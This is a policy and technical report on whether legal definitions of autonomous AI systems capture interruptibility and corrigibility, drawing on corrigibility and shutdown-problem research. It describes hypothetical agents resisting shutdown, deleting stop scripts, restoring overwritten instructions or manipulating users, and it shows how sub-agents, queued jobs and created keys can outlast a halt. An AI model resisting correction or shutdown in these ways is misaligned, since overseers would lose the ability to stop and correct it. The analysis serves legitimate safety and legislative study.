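# Do statutory definitions of autonomous systems track interruptibility and corrigibility?

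## What a legal definition of autonomy does, and what an AI agent is

An autonomous system, in the loose sense common in legislation, is a machine or program that acts for some time without a person directing each step. Laws on artificial intelligence, weapons, road vehicles, machinery and software agents use the word "autonomous" or a related term such as "semi-autonomous". Each of these laws needs a definition because the ordinary meaning of "autonomous" ranges from a thermostat to a hypothetical machine that chooses its own purposes, and a company has to know where its obligations begin.

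Two properties matter for keeping control of an autonomous system. *Interruptibility* means that people can stop the system while it runs and that the stop takes full effect. *Corrigibility* is the disposition to accept a stop, correction or modification without resisting, deceiving or steering the people who make it. A system's degree of autonomy doesn't determine either property. A robot vacuum cleaner can work alone all afternoon and still stop at the press of a button. A program that asks permission before every step may already have sent a bank a payment order that stopping the program won't cancel. The question is whether statutory definitions of autonomy distinguish the systems that people can stop and correct from the ones they cannot.

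### What a definition does in a statute

A statutory definition fixes what a word means in a particular text, whereas a dictionary records how people use it. The Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*, an article in its guide for drafters, calls such statutory definitions stipulative. They govern the word throughout the text and, unless a contrary intention appears, in other enactments on the same subject. They can depart from ordinary usage. The *Commonwealth Legislative Drafting Manual* gives examples in which a cinema counts as a theatre and a powered mower does not count as a motor vehicle. The NSW Parliamentary Counsel's Office, which drafts legislation for the Australian state of New South Wales, also separates exhaustive definitions from inclusive ones. An exhaustive definition usually begins with "means" and limits the word to what the definition states. An inclusive one usually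 begins with "includes" and adds its items to what the word already covered, so a system with none of the listed features may still count.

The effect of a legal definition depends on how the rest of the law uses the term. Most are *scope definitions*, which decide which systems the law applies to. A *trigger definition* names an event or behaviour that sets off a duty or a power, and a system within the law's scope may never meet it. California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act contain such triggers (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Under these laws, a developer must report certain critical safety incidents, including a model deceiving the developer to subvert its controls.

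A definition can also form an element of a criminal offence. The prosecution then has to prove that the machine was an autonomous system, and many courts resolve real doubt about the wording in the defendant's favour, so a vague definition is a bigger problem there than in a registration rule. Finally, other statutes can borrow the term. California Globe's *More on Drafting Definitions in California Legislation* recommends cross-referencing an existing definition for uniformity. The risk is that a definition written for an annual reporting requirement will later be used to determine which machines a ministry may switch off.

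Small changes of wording move these boundaries a long way. Take an invented clause:

> An autonomous system is software that can act on other computers without a person's approval. Whoever operates an autonomous system must register it.

Suppose a law requires anyone who operates software that can act without human approval to register. A company's maintenance software asks an engineer before every change, but a setting can turn off these requests. The company must register because the software *can* act without approval. If the law said "does" instead of "can", the company would not have to register as long as the requests stayed on. If the law kept "can" but said "sells" instead of "operates", the vendor would have to register instead. Neither change would affect whether the engineer could stop the software.

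### Which texts bind, and whom

An enacted statute binds the people it names, and courts enforce it, but a bill has no legal force. Some of the most detailed wording on stopping AI is in bills that have not become law, which are still a good source of drafting ideas. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, has not passed.

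"Regulation" has two meanings. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, it usually means a rule that an agency or minister makes under a power granted by statute. Such a rule has the force of law, but a court can strike it down if it exceeds that power. In the European Union, a regulation, such as the EU AI Act, is in effect primary legislation and applies directly in every member state.

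A military directive is an instruction from a defence ministry to its own officials and forces. It binds them through the chain of command, and the ministry can revise it without asking the legislature. It normally applies to a weapons manufacturer only as a term in a contract. Guidance and official FAQs rank lower. They explain how an authority reads the law, and companies sensibly plan around them, but a court may read the law differently. Voluntary agreements have no legal force. One example is the accord on superintelligence that President Trump and AI executives signed in September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding".

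Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. Anyone comparing definitions should therefore check a text's legal force before assessing its wording.

### How engineers build an AI agent

"Agent" has no settled meaning among engineers either. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. For the purpose of stopping an AI agent, we can define it as a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools and permissions, so that it takes actions toward a goal over many steps.

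Suppose a company that runs a booking website sets up an agent to maintain it. The agent has shell access, so it can run commands on the company's servers. It also has an account with the cloud provider that rents out those servers, and permission to start sub-agents that work under it. The company instructs it to "keep the service healthy". That job has no end point, and the agent has to choose its own intermediate aims, a pattern known as open-ended goal pursuit.

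The model at the centre of this arrangement only writes text. Everything else belongs to the program around it, which engineers call the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as run a command.
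3. If it is a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The turn ends when the model returns a message with no further tool call.

One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. When the booking site goes down at night, the model might request the error log, find that the disk is full, request the deletion of old files, check that the site is working again and write a summary that nobody reads until morning.

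The division of labour between model and program matters legally because a halt can take effect in the program, whatever the model writes. As Perez points out, a model's output becomes an action only when the program executes it. Joshi (2026) applies the same idea to design in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, recommending that the harness treat the model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision".

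Limits on an agent's authority are often looser in practice. The program holds credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that whatever the model outputs runs by default with the full authority of the machine's user. Approval prompts and sandboxes narrow that authority only at the agent's outer boundary. The same team tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions. If the maintenance agent can delete a server, so can a sub-agent that it started to read a log.

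Memory lets an agent's work outlast a conversation. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that kept long-term notes and daily logs in files. Each agent could edit all of its files, including the one containing its operating instructions. Every thirty minutes, a "heartbeat" prompted each agent to work through a checklist, and scheduled tasks called cron jobs ran at set times. Commercial products have similar features. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes "routines" that run on the company's cloud machines with the user's laptop closed and no approval prompts during a run. Actions a routine takes through linked accounts appear under the user's name.

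Li and colleagues compared five widely used agents and found that all of them had shell access, sub-agents, persistent memory and scheduling, at least in partial form. None of the five had a documented way to suspend a live run. These features don't ensure that an agent can use them well for long unattended work. In Shapira and colleagues' two-week experiment in early 2026, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents mostly asked their owners for instructions instead of using the timer to pursue goals. But newer models have since overtaken the ones in that experiment, and a model needs no initiative to run a job that the operator schedules.

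### Where a person can stop it

The engineer at the booking company could type "stop" into the conversation. Whether that works depends on how the model responds to the message, so it is a matter of corrigibility. An agent can also be too compliant. According to Perez, one of Shapira and colleagues' agents shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

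Halting the program, or something it runs on, does not depend on the model complying. Perez lists six places to impose a halt, from the model down to the power supply. For the maintenance agent, these reduce to four where a person could act.

| Where the person acts | Who can act there | What ends | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| User session | The engineer at the keyboard | The current turn | Background sessions, sub-agents, scheduled jobs, commands already sent |
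| Operator account | The booking company | The program's access to servers and tools | Work other services have accepted; keys the agent created earlier |
| Provider's inference service, which runs the model | The model's provider | New output from that model | The program, its scripts and tool calls already issued |
| Hardware | The data centre or cloud operator | Everything on those machines | Copies and jobs on other machines |

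**The user session.** Closing a window is the weakest of the four. According to Anthropic's documentation on scheduled tasks, closing the terminal stops a session's tasks from firing, unless the user has moved the session to the background, where it keeps running without a terminal. If a user is attached to an idle background session, pressing Ctrl+C twice detaches them but leaves a self-paced loop running. Pressing Esc first stops the loop.

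Li and colleagues found that an agent can report cancelling a process that is still running, because the task number it reports may refer to a wrapper around the process and not to the process itself. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls of six open-source frameworks for building agents, using small scripted workflows with no model involved. Five of the six offer an approval gate, meant to hold an action until a person decides. In all five, the gate held its own branch of the work, but an action on a parallel branch went ahead during the pause. When live models drove the frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not happen on more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time. The defect is well established, but it is unclear how often it occurs in everyday use.

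The company can go further than its engineer by ending the program, revoking its keys and closing the cloud account. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) construct a case in which even several of these steps together are not enough. In a version adapted to the booking site, the agent queues a job with the cloud provider during the evening to replace two servers at 3 a.m. At midnight the company cancels the agent's task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's key and sees the process exit. The task has been cancelled and the process has stopped, but the provider still replaces the servers at 3 a.m. because it accepted the job before midnight and does not check the key again.

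Revoking an agent's key may also fail to end its access, because the agent may have used that key to create new ones. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an active session, from deprovisioning, which removes the agent's identity and all its entitlements. If the company only revokes the identity, it may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes a fixed clean-up routine at termination that cancels unfinished tool requests, revokes the tokens, closes the sessions and writes a final audit record.

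The firm that runs the model's inference service can refuse to answer the program's requests. This can cut off more users than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. Refusing requests also may not stop everything the agent has set in motion. A clean-up script that the maintenance agent has already started needs no further output from the model. The program may also be able to use a different service. According to Bolin, an operator can point Codex at any service that accepts the same form of request.

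Cutting power to the hardware stops whatever is running on it. But the program and the model ordinarily run on servers that belong to different firms, as Perez notes, so a single power cut ordinarily wouldn't stop both. A power cut may also corrupt the logs of what the agent had been doing. In the booking company's case, it might take down the website too, which gives everyone involved a reason to hesitate.

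Halting the agent at any of these points does not reverse what it has already done, such as deleting files or sending emails. Stopping a system and repairing its effects are separate tasks, so a law intended to achieve both must include a requirement for each.

Under the invented clause, the maintenance agent is an autonomous system because it can act on other computers without a person's approval, so the company must register it. The company may keep a current list of every key, sub-agent and queued job and have rehearsed a procedure that shuts them all down within a minute, or it may have no such list and learn of the three o'clock job only when it starts. The clause imposes the same duty in both cases, and an official reading the register could not tell which case applied.

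## Turning interruptibility and corrigibility into tests for a legal text

We need more exact definitions of "people can stop it" and "it accepts correction" to check whether a real statutory definition has the same gap as the invented registration clause. Researchers have published several since 2015, mostly in mathematical work on idealised agents. These definitions show how many different things "can be shut down" may mean, although the theorems built on them don't transfer directly to statutes.

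### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. They list four minimum conditions:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the damage.
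4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

A simple program can easily meet these conditions. Soares and colleagues point out that programmers have no trouble making a weak agent shut down at the press of a button. The task becomes difficult when an agent is capable enough to disable the shutdown code, talk the programmers out of pressing the button, or build other agents that have no button.

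To explain why an agent might resist shutdown, the paper models it as a maximiser of expected utility, meaning it picks the action with the highest expected score on some scale. On almost any scale, an agent can score more by staying on than by being switched off. An obvious fix is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. But if the reward is too small, the agent gains by preventing the press, and if it is too large, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose.

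A technique called utility indifference tries to make the two cases worth the same. Write U_N for the score on the normal task, U_S for the score for shutting down properly, and *a* for the agent's first action. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

E stands for expected value. The first term adds the score the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second cancels any gain from being off. An agent built this way shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up any of its normal score to change the chance of a press.

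The agent also won't give up anything to keep the machines it creates stoppable. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the stop command takes even a little effort, the agent leaves that feature out, because the correction compensates it for the lower shutdown score. The correction can also lead the agent to arrange for its own button to be pressed. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The formula therefore assigns the arm a value of 10, and the agent builds it.

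The building site is the more useful example for a reader of statutes because it shows that a legally required stop button could reliably stop the agent while the cranes keep moving.

### What a machine learns from interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied the narrower question of whether repeated interruptions would teach a reinforcement learning system to avoid being interrupted. Such a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

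Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes and leave the rain to them.

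A learning agent is *safely interruptible*, in Orseau and Armstrong's sense, if this bias disappears over time. In the long run, the agent behaves as well as it would have if it expected no further interruption. Some common learning methods already have the property and others lack it, depending on one term in the formula that updates the agent's estimates. Both of the methods below estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of what comes next:

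- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the value of the *best* action available in the next situation.
- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), the value of the action that the agent *actually takes* next.

Here r is the reward, γ the discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) the current estimate of the value of taking action a′ in the next situation s′. If a person forces the robot to stop, the forced action enters Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's. When the example is reduced to a single step, Q-learning values being outside at 1, because carrying a box is the best action there, while Sarsa averages in the shutdowns and gets 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing the update slightly, so that it uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

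The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so during learning the button's reliability has to start below 100 per cent and rise towards it. Under one schedule the proofs allow, with its constant set to 1, a press takes effect 90 per cent of the time once the robot has been in a situation 100 times, and 99 per cent after 10,000. No safety inspector would accept that in an emergency stop. "Safely interruptible" here describes what a machine learns from being stopped, whereas a legal duty to provide a stop usually concerns whether the machine halts. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods can be safely interruptible, and most reinforcement learning on today's language models uses such methods.

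### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the machine unsure of its own objective instead of adjusting the score for shutdown. A robot is trying to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

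Suppose the robot believes that its planned action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| The robot's move | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless human | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 6 − 14e |

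A human who makes no mistakes allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 and the robot has a positive incentive to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the human is rational and the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Human error lowers the value of waiting. When the error rate e reaches 6/14, or about 0.43, waiting is worth no more than switching off, and above that rate the robot shuts itself down.

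That outcome is inconvenient but harmless. If the robot is more confident and puts the chance that the action is good at 0.9, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e. The two are equal at e = 2/11, or about 0.18, and a robot that expects the human to be wrong more often than that does best by bypassing the human. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They model mistakes as more likely when little is at stake, whereas e is constant here to keep the arithmetic simple.

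The model assumes that the robot's only aim is the human's benefit, that the human can tell a good plan from a bad one, and that the robot can learn whether a plan is good only from the human's decision. Its creators acknowledge that without the last assumption, the robot might disable the switch, gather information elsewhere and then decide. Critics have challenged the other assumptions. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain it will learn people's actual preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each side sees only part of the situation, the robot can have a reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. Simple remedies, such as giving the human more information, may make the problem worse.

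So the game gives a reason to build machines that are unsure of their objectives, but it doesn't prove that any particular machine will defer. It also shows that deference depends partly on who holds the switch. A legal test therefore has to specify whose stop command counts. An agent that obeys every stranger, like the one that deleted its files for an impostor in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, isn't corrigible in the usual sense.

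### Definitions based on behaviour

Courts can't inspect a machine's incentives directly. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer a definition that depends on what a system does and what follows from it. Their example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping a person talking. It could steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after the person does. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

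- **Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 the shutdown. The "do" means that we impose the request, so the condition also applies in situations where this person would never have made it.
- **Vigilance.** The system ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, in expectation, than stopping. Hiding bad news from the human would violate this.
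- **Caution.** Shutting the system down must not leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline, in expectation. Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

S = 0 counts as shutdown only if any subagents have shut down too, so the definition covers the crane problem. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions is beneficial on balance. They concede that it could still manipulate people in other ways, for example by curing cancer while persuading them to give it more computing power.

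An outsider can test obedience without seeing the system's internals, which is an advantage in a legal dispute. Vigilance and caution are harder to use because both depend on what is truly good for the human, and nobody has a measure of that. The definition also describes a system together with a particular person, so a product could pass with an attentive operator and fail with a distracted one. A statute that adopted this definition would need to specify the operator as well as the machine.

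It would also need a time limit. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition that lets an agent resist for a while, or even influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. That may be good enough for a mathematical result about long-run behaviour, but for the booking company, stopping on Thursday after an instruction on Monday is too late.

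In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He contrasts powerful agents with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. MuZero presumably has no idea that anyone could switch it off and no means of preventing it, so its goals make no difference to whether it stops. Thornley proves three theorems about agents that can interfere with their buttons:

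1. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it.
2. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. A patient agent will pay costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when he says so. A request also gives the agent evidence that carrying on may end badly. Thorstad therefore restates the problem as shutting down on request in specified circumstances. He also drops the ban on causing a request, since an agent that brings about its own shutdown before a disaster helps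 people. His reply works only for agents that care enough about what people want, and the disagreement is over whether future agents will. Experiments on current models have found both compliance and resistance. Someone testing a legal text doesn't have to settle this, because they only need to imagine one system that complies and one that doesn't.

Proposed solutions also have drawbacks. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a productive hour to a wasted one, but it would choose at random between an hour and a day, so it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thorstad objects that this loses useful work. In a small test game he describes, pressing a button extends play from two steps to five and brings more coins within reach, but an agent trained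 this way presses it only about half the time, however many more coins it could collect. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects this work to the off-switch game by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person and can block or cause its own shutdown.

### Five matched pairs

"Can be shut down" may refer to at least five properties in these papers and in the engineering of AI agents. To separate them, we can compare two versions of the booking site's maintenance agent that differ in only one property and ask whether a definition treats the two versions differently.

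| Pair | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop control | The company has a command that ends the run | No such command exists, and the run goes on until the agent finishes |
| 2. Reach | The stop also ends the sub-agents and cancels queued jobs | The stop ends only the main program, and the job queued for 3 a.m. goes ahead |
| 3. Compliance | The agent accepts the stop | The agent tries to delete the stop script |
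| 4. Task | "Replace the expired security certificate, then finish" | "Keep the service healthy" |
| 5. Tools | The agent runs commands on the servers | The agent only writes a nightly report |

Each pair should differ in only one property, but it is easy to change two at once. Someone can always cut the power to an agent, so the stop-control pair has to specify who is trying to stop it. Here it is the booking company, which can't enter its cloud provider's data centre.

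For the reach pair, we have to define a complete stop. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent running a building site should drop its control of the machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or stay partly active for days to take down what it has built. Carey and Everitt raise the same difficulty for a system that runs an electricity network. The definition is simpler for the maintenance agent, where a complete stop leaves no sub-agent running and no job waiting.

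In the compliance pair, the agent's attempt to resist has to fail. If it succeeded in deleting the stop script, the company would no longer have a working stop control, and the pair would test two properties. Suppose the program around the model blocks the deletion, and both versions halt on command. Both are interruptible, but only the version that doesn't try to resist is corrigible. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system "that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because it may eventually find a way. Resistance can also be subtler. Thornley notes that an agent resists if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids shutdown by doing satisfactory work.

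This pair should also cover whether the agent accepts modification. Nayebi (2026), restating the 2015 conditions, describes a corrigible system as one that remains open to correction, shutdown or modification. Suppose the company rewrites the agent's instructions. One version of the agent follows the new instructions, and the other tries to restore the old file from a backup. A definition might treat these two versions differently even if it ignored resistance to a stop, so both the stop test and the modification test are worth running. An agent may also accept changes while influencing what they are. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent that learns from people's corrections has an incentive to manipulate those people into removing the barriers to a higher score.

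The task and tools pairs aren't about stopping itself, but they are included because people often infer from them whether a system can be stopped. A task with an end point seems controlled because it finishes by itself, but that gives nobody the power to end it early. An agent with an open-ended task has more to gain from staying on, and Thornley's result about patience suggests that its incentive to resist being stopped grows with the time horizon. Tools give it the means to resist. A definition that singles out open-ended or tool-using systems may identify those that would do the most damage if a stop failed, but it doesn't show whether the stop would fail.

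Lassiter and Bent's survey of AI agents treats several of these properties as separate dimensions: autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and interaction with an environment, which includes tool use. A legal definition may combine them in one sentence, and the pairs help to separate them.

### The procedure

The following procedure is original to this report and has no official standing. It takes its questions from the technical definitions and answers them by ordinary statutory interpretation.

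1. **Fix the text and its legal status.** Record the exact version and date, and whether it is enacted law, a bill or guidance. If the law is in force only in part, record which parts.
2. **Split the definition into elements.** List each condition that a system has to meet and note whether "and" or "or" joins them. Mark words such as "can", "does" and "designed to", and whether the definition is exhaustive or inclusive.
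3. **Run the five pairs.** Check both versions in each pair against every element. If the answer turns on a disputed word, write down the word and the answer under each reading.
4. **Record "covers" and "tracks" separately.** A definition covers a version that falls within it. It tracks a property if it covers one version and leaves out the other.
5. **Look for a duty or trigger that supplies what the definition lacks.** Search the rest of the law for a requirement to provide a stop, for example, or an obligation to report resistance.

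The invented clause has no legal force. Its definition has three elements: software, the ability to act on other computers, and the absence of a person's approval. In the first four pairs, both versions of the maintenance agent meet all three, so the definition covers both. In the tools pair, it covers the version that runs commands but not the one that only writes reports. The clause therefore tracks tool use but none of the other properties, and its only duty, to register, does not require a system to have any of them.

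Suppose the legislature adds a sentence requiring every operator to be able to halt the system, its sub-agents and its queued jobs within one minute. The definition still covers both versions in the reach pair, so it still doesn't track reach. But only the company whose stop misses the 3 a.m. job is now breaking the law. Someone who read the definition alone could conclude that the law treats both companies the same, which is why the last step matters and why a "no" in the "tracks" column isn't by itself a criticism.

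A "yes" doesn't necessarily mean the definition is good, either. A definition limited to "software equipped with a manual override" tracks whether a stop control exists, but it covers the version of a system that has one and leaves the version without one unregulated. The record should therefore show which version the definition covers as well as whether it distinguishes the two.

The pairs can't show how a definition performs across a real market, where the properties occur together. If nearly every tool-using agent on sale also had poor stop controls, a definition based on tool use would happen to cover most of the agents with poor stop controls. That would hold only until a vendor built a tool-using agent with a good stop control, or an agent with a poor one that fell outside the definition.

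### Needing no intervention and permitting none

Many definitions describe an autonomous system as one that "operates without human intervention". This normally means that the system can carry on if nobody steps in, and it doesn't specify what happens if somebody does. A reader worried about control may easily take it to mean that people cannot interrupt the system, so this mistake deserves its own check.

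Like the robot vacuum cleaner, Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot works alone and still has a stop button. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and a system can have that capacity whether or not people can stop it. The two questions give four combinations:

| | People can stop it partway | People cannot stop it partway |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs no person while it works** | The warehouse robot | A maintenance agent whose vendor provided no stop command |
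| **Needs a person to approve its work** | An agent that asks before each change and ends on command | A car wash that starts when the driver confirms and has no stop button |

The rows of this table differ in whether the system needs a person to operate, and the columns differ in whether it is interruptible. A definition that tests only for the first difference cannot distinguish the two versions of the maintenance agent in the stop-control pair. Both work through the night with nobody stepping in, so "operates without human intervention" covers them both.

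A vendor who misreads the phrase may think that adding a stop button takes its product outside the law, but the product still runs unattended and the law still applies. An official may make the opposite mistake and treat a required approval as proof of control, but a driver who presses "confirm" at a car wash cannot stop the brushes.

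## Testing general AI laws: a wide definition, with the duty to allow a stop placed elsewhere

The EU AI Act uses wording similar to "operates without human intervention." The European Commission's *Recital 12* page gives the Act's official explanation of autonomy, which is that AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and can to some degree operate without human intervention. Recitals form the explanatory preamble of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but recitals create no duties themselves.

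The Act is a general AI law, meaning that it applies across sectors rather than to one kind of machine. Most general AI laws describe either systems with "varying levels of autonomy" or systems that serve "human-defined objectives". Neither wording distinguishes AI agents that people can stop from those they can't. In the EU, a separate article requires a stop control, and it applies to far fewer systems than the definition covers.

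### Two wordings with one origin

Both wordings come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. In 2019 it defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. In 2023 it dropped "human-defined", allowed the objectives to be explicit or implicit, and added that the system infers how to generate its outputs. The 2023 text ends with the statement that AI systems differ in their autonomy and in their adaptiveness after deployment. In its explanatory memorandum, the OECD describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement once people have delegated a task to it. It adds that people can supervise the system at any stage of its life, so autonomy in this sense was not meant to rule out supervision.

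The OECD text isn't binding, but several legislatures have adopted versions of it. The EU's version, Article 3(1) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, moves autonomy into the definition itself by describing an AI system as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". California Government Code section 11546.45.5, which requires an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, refers to a system that varies in its level of autonomy. This most sensibly means that some systems have more autonomy than others, though read literally it describes a single system whose autonomy changes. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, describes systems with varying autonomy and adaptiveness that work toward given objectives, but doesn't specify who gives them.

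US federal law kept the 2019 wording, which Congress enacted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (15 U.S.C. 9401). The Act coordinates federal research and doesn't regulate companies' products, although other federal texts have borrowed its definition. The Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1723* (2026) copies the definition almost word for word. The legislature sent the bill to the governor with an effective date of 1 July 2026. Apart from that date and a note on where the text goes in the state code, the bill contains only the definition, so it imposes no duties until another statute uses the term.

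### How the European Commission reads the EU definition

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act into seven elements. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Three of the elements, autonomy, adaptiveness and objectives, might seem to relate to control.

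The Commission requires very little autonomy, excluding only systems designed to work entirely under manual human control. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it generates the output by itself. An agent that asks an engineer before every change therefore has enough autonomy, as does a chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it.

In practice, the definition excludes ordinary software through a different element, the requirement that an AI system *infer* how to generate its outputs. Programs that only follow rules written by people don't meet it. One of the Commission's examples is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores them with fixed rules. Unlike the idle chatbot, this program falls outside the definition, even though it may choose every move without help. A script that deletes old files every night would also fall outside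 it, even if nobody could stop the script.

Adaptiveness means self-learning that changes a system's behaviour while it is in use. Article 3(1) provides only that a system "may" have it, so the Commission treats it as optional. Adaptiveness is different from corrigibility, because a system that learns from its surroundings may or may not accept changes that people make to it. Suppose one version of the booking site's maintenance agent follows its rewritten instructions, while another restores the old ones from a backup. The definition covers both versions, whether or not they learn.

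Objectives can be explicit, such as a score the developer programs the system to maximise, or implicit, in which case people deduce them from the system's behaviour. Implicit objectives may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The Commission distinguishes both kinds from the *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider has in mind. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department do its work. The distinction matters because the duty to allow a stop depends on the intended purpose, not the objectives.

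### Running the five pairs

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) states that an AI agent satisfies every element of Article 3(1). The maintenance agent clearly does, because it runs on machines, infers its next step with a language model and changes the company's servers, which are part of a virtual environment. The wording on autonomy covers agents that need confirmation for each action as well as agents that need none.

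The five matched pairs compare two versions of that agent which differ in one property. Applying both wordings to them gives these results:

| Pair | "Varying levels of autonomy" | "Human-defined objectives" |
|---|---|---|
| Stop control: a stop command exists, or none does | Covers both | Covers both |
| Reach: the stop ends sub-agents and queued jobs, or only the main program | Covers both | Covers both |
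| Compliance: the agent accepts the stop, or tries to delete the stop script | Covers both | Covers both, on the better reading |
| Task: replace a certificate and finish, or keep the service healthy | Covers both | Covers both |
| Tools: the agent runs commands, or only writes a nightly report | Covers both | Covers both if the report makes recommendations; otherwise arguable |

In the stop-control pair, the version without a stop command is no more autonomous in the Commission's sense than the version with one. Both are designed to work without a person directing each output, and the definition doesn't address what happens when a person steps in. The same is true of the reach pair. In the compliance pair, the version that complies and the version that tries to delete the stop script both receive input and infer outputs.

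A language model that writes a nightly report qualifies under Article 3(1), which includes content and recommendations among its outputs. The tools pair is still a closer case, because the definition also mentions influence on an environment, which might seem to require action. The Commission excludes software that only displays data, such as a dashboard of sales averages, because it involves no learning, reasoning or modelling. It would exclude a nightly chart of server load for the same reason, whether or not the software had access to tools.

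Mississippi's definition is less clear here because it lists predictions, recommendations and decisions but not content. It covers a report that recommends replacing a disk, but arguably not one that only recounts the night's events. However, the next sentence of the definition refers to systems that formulate "options for information or action", which favours including the second report.

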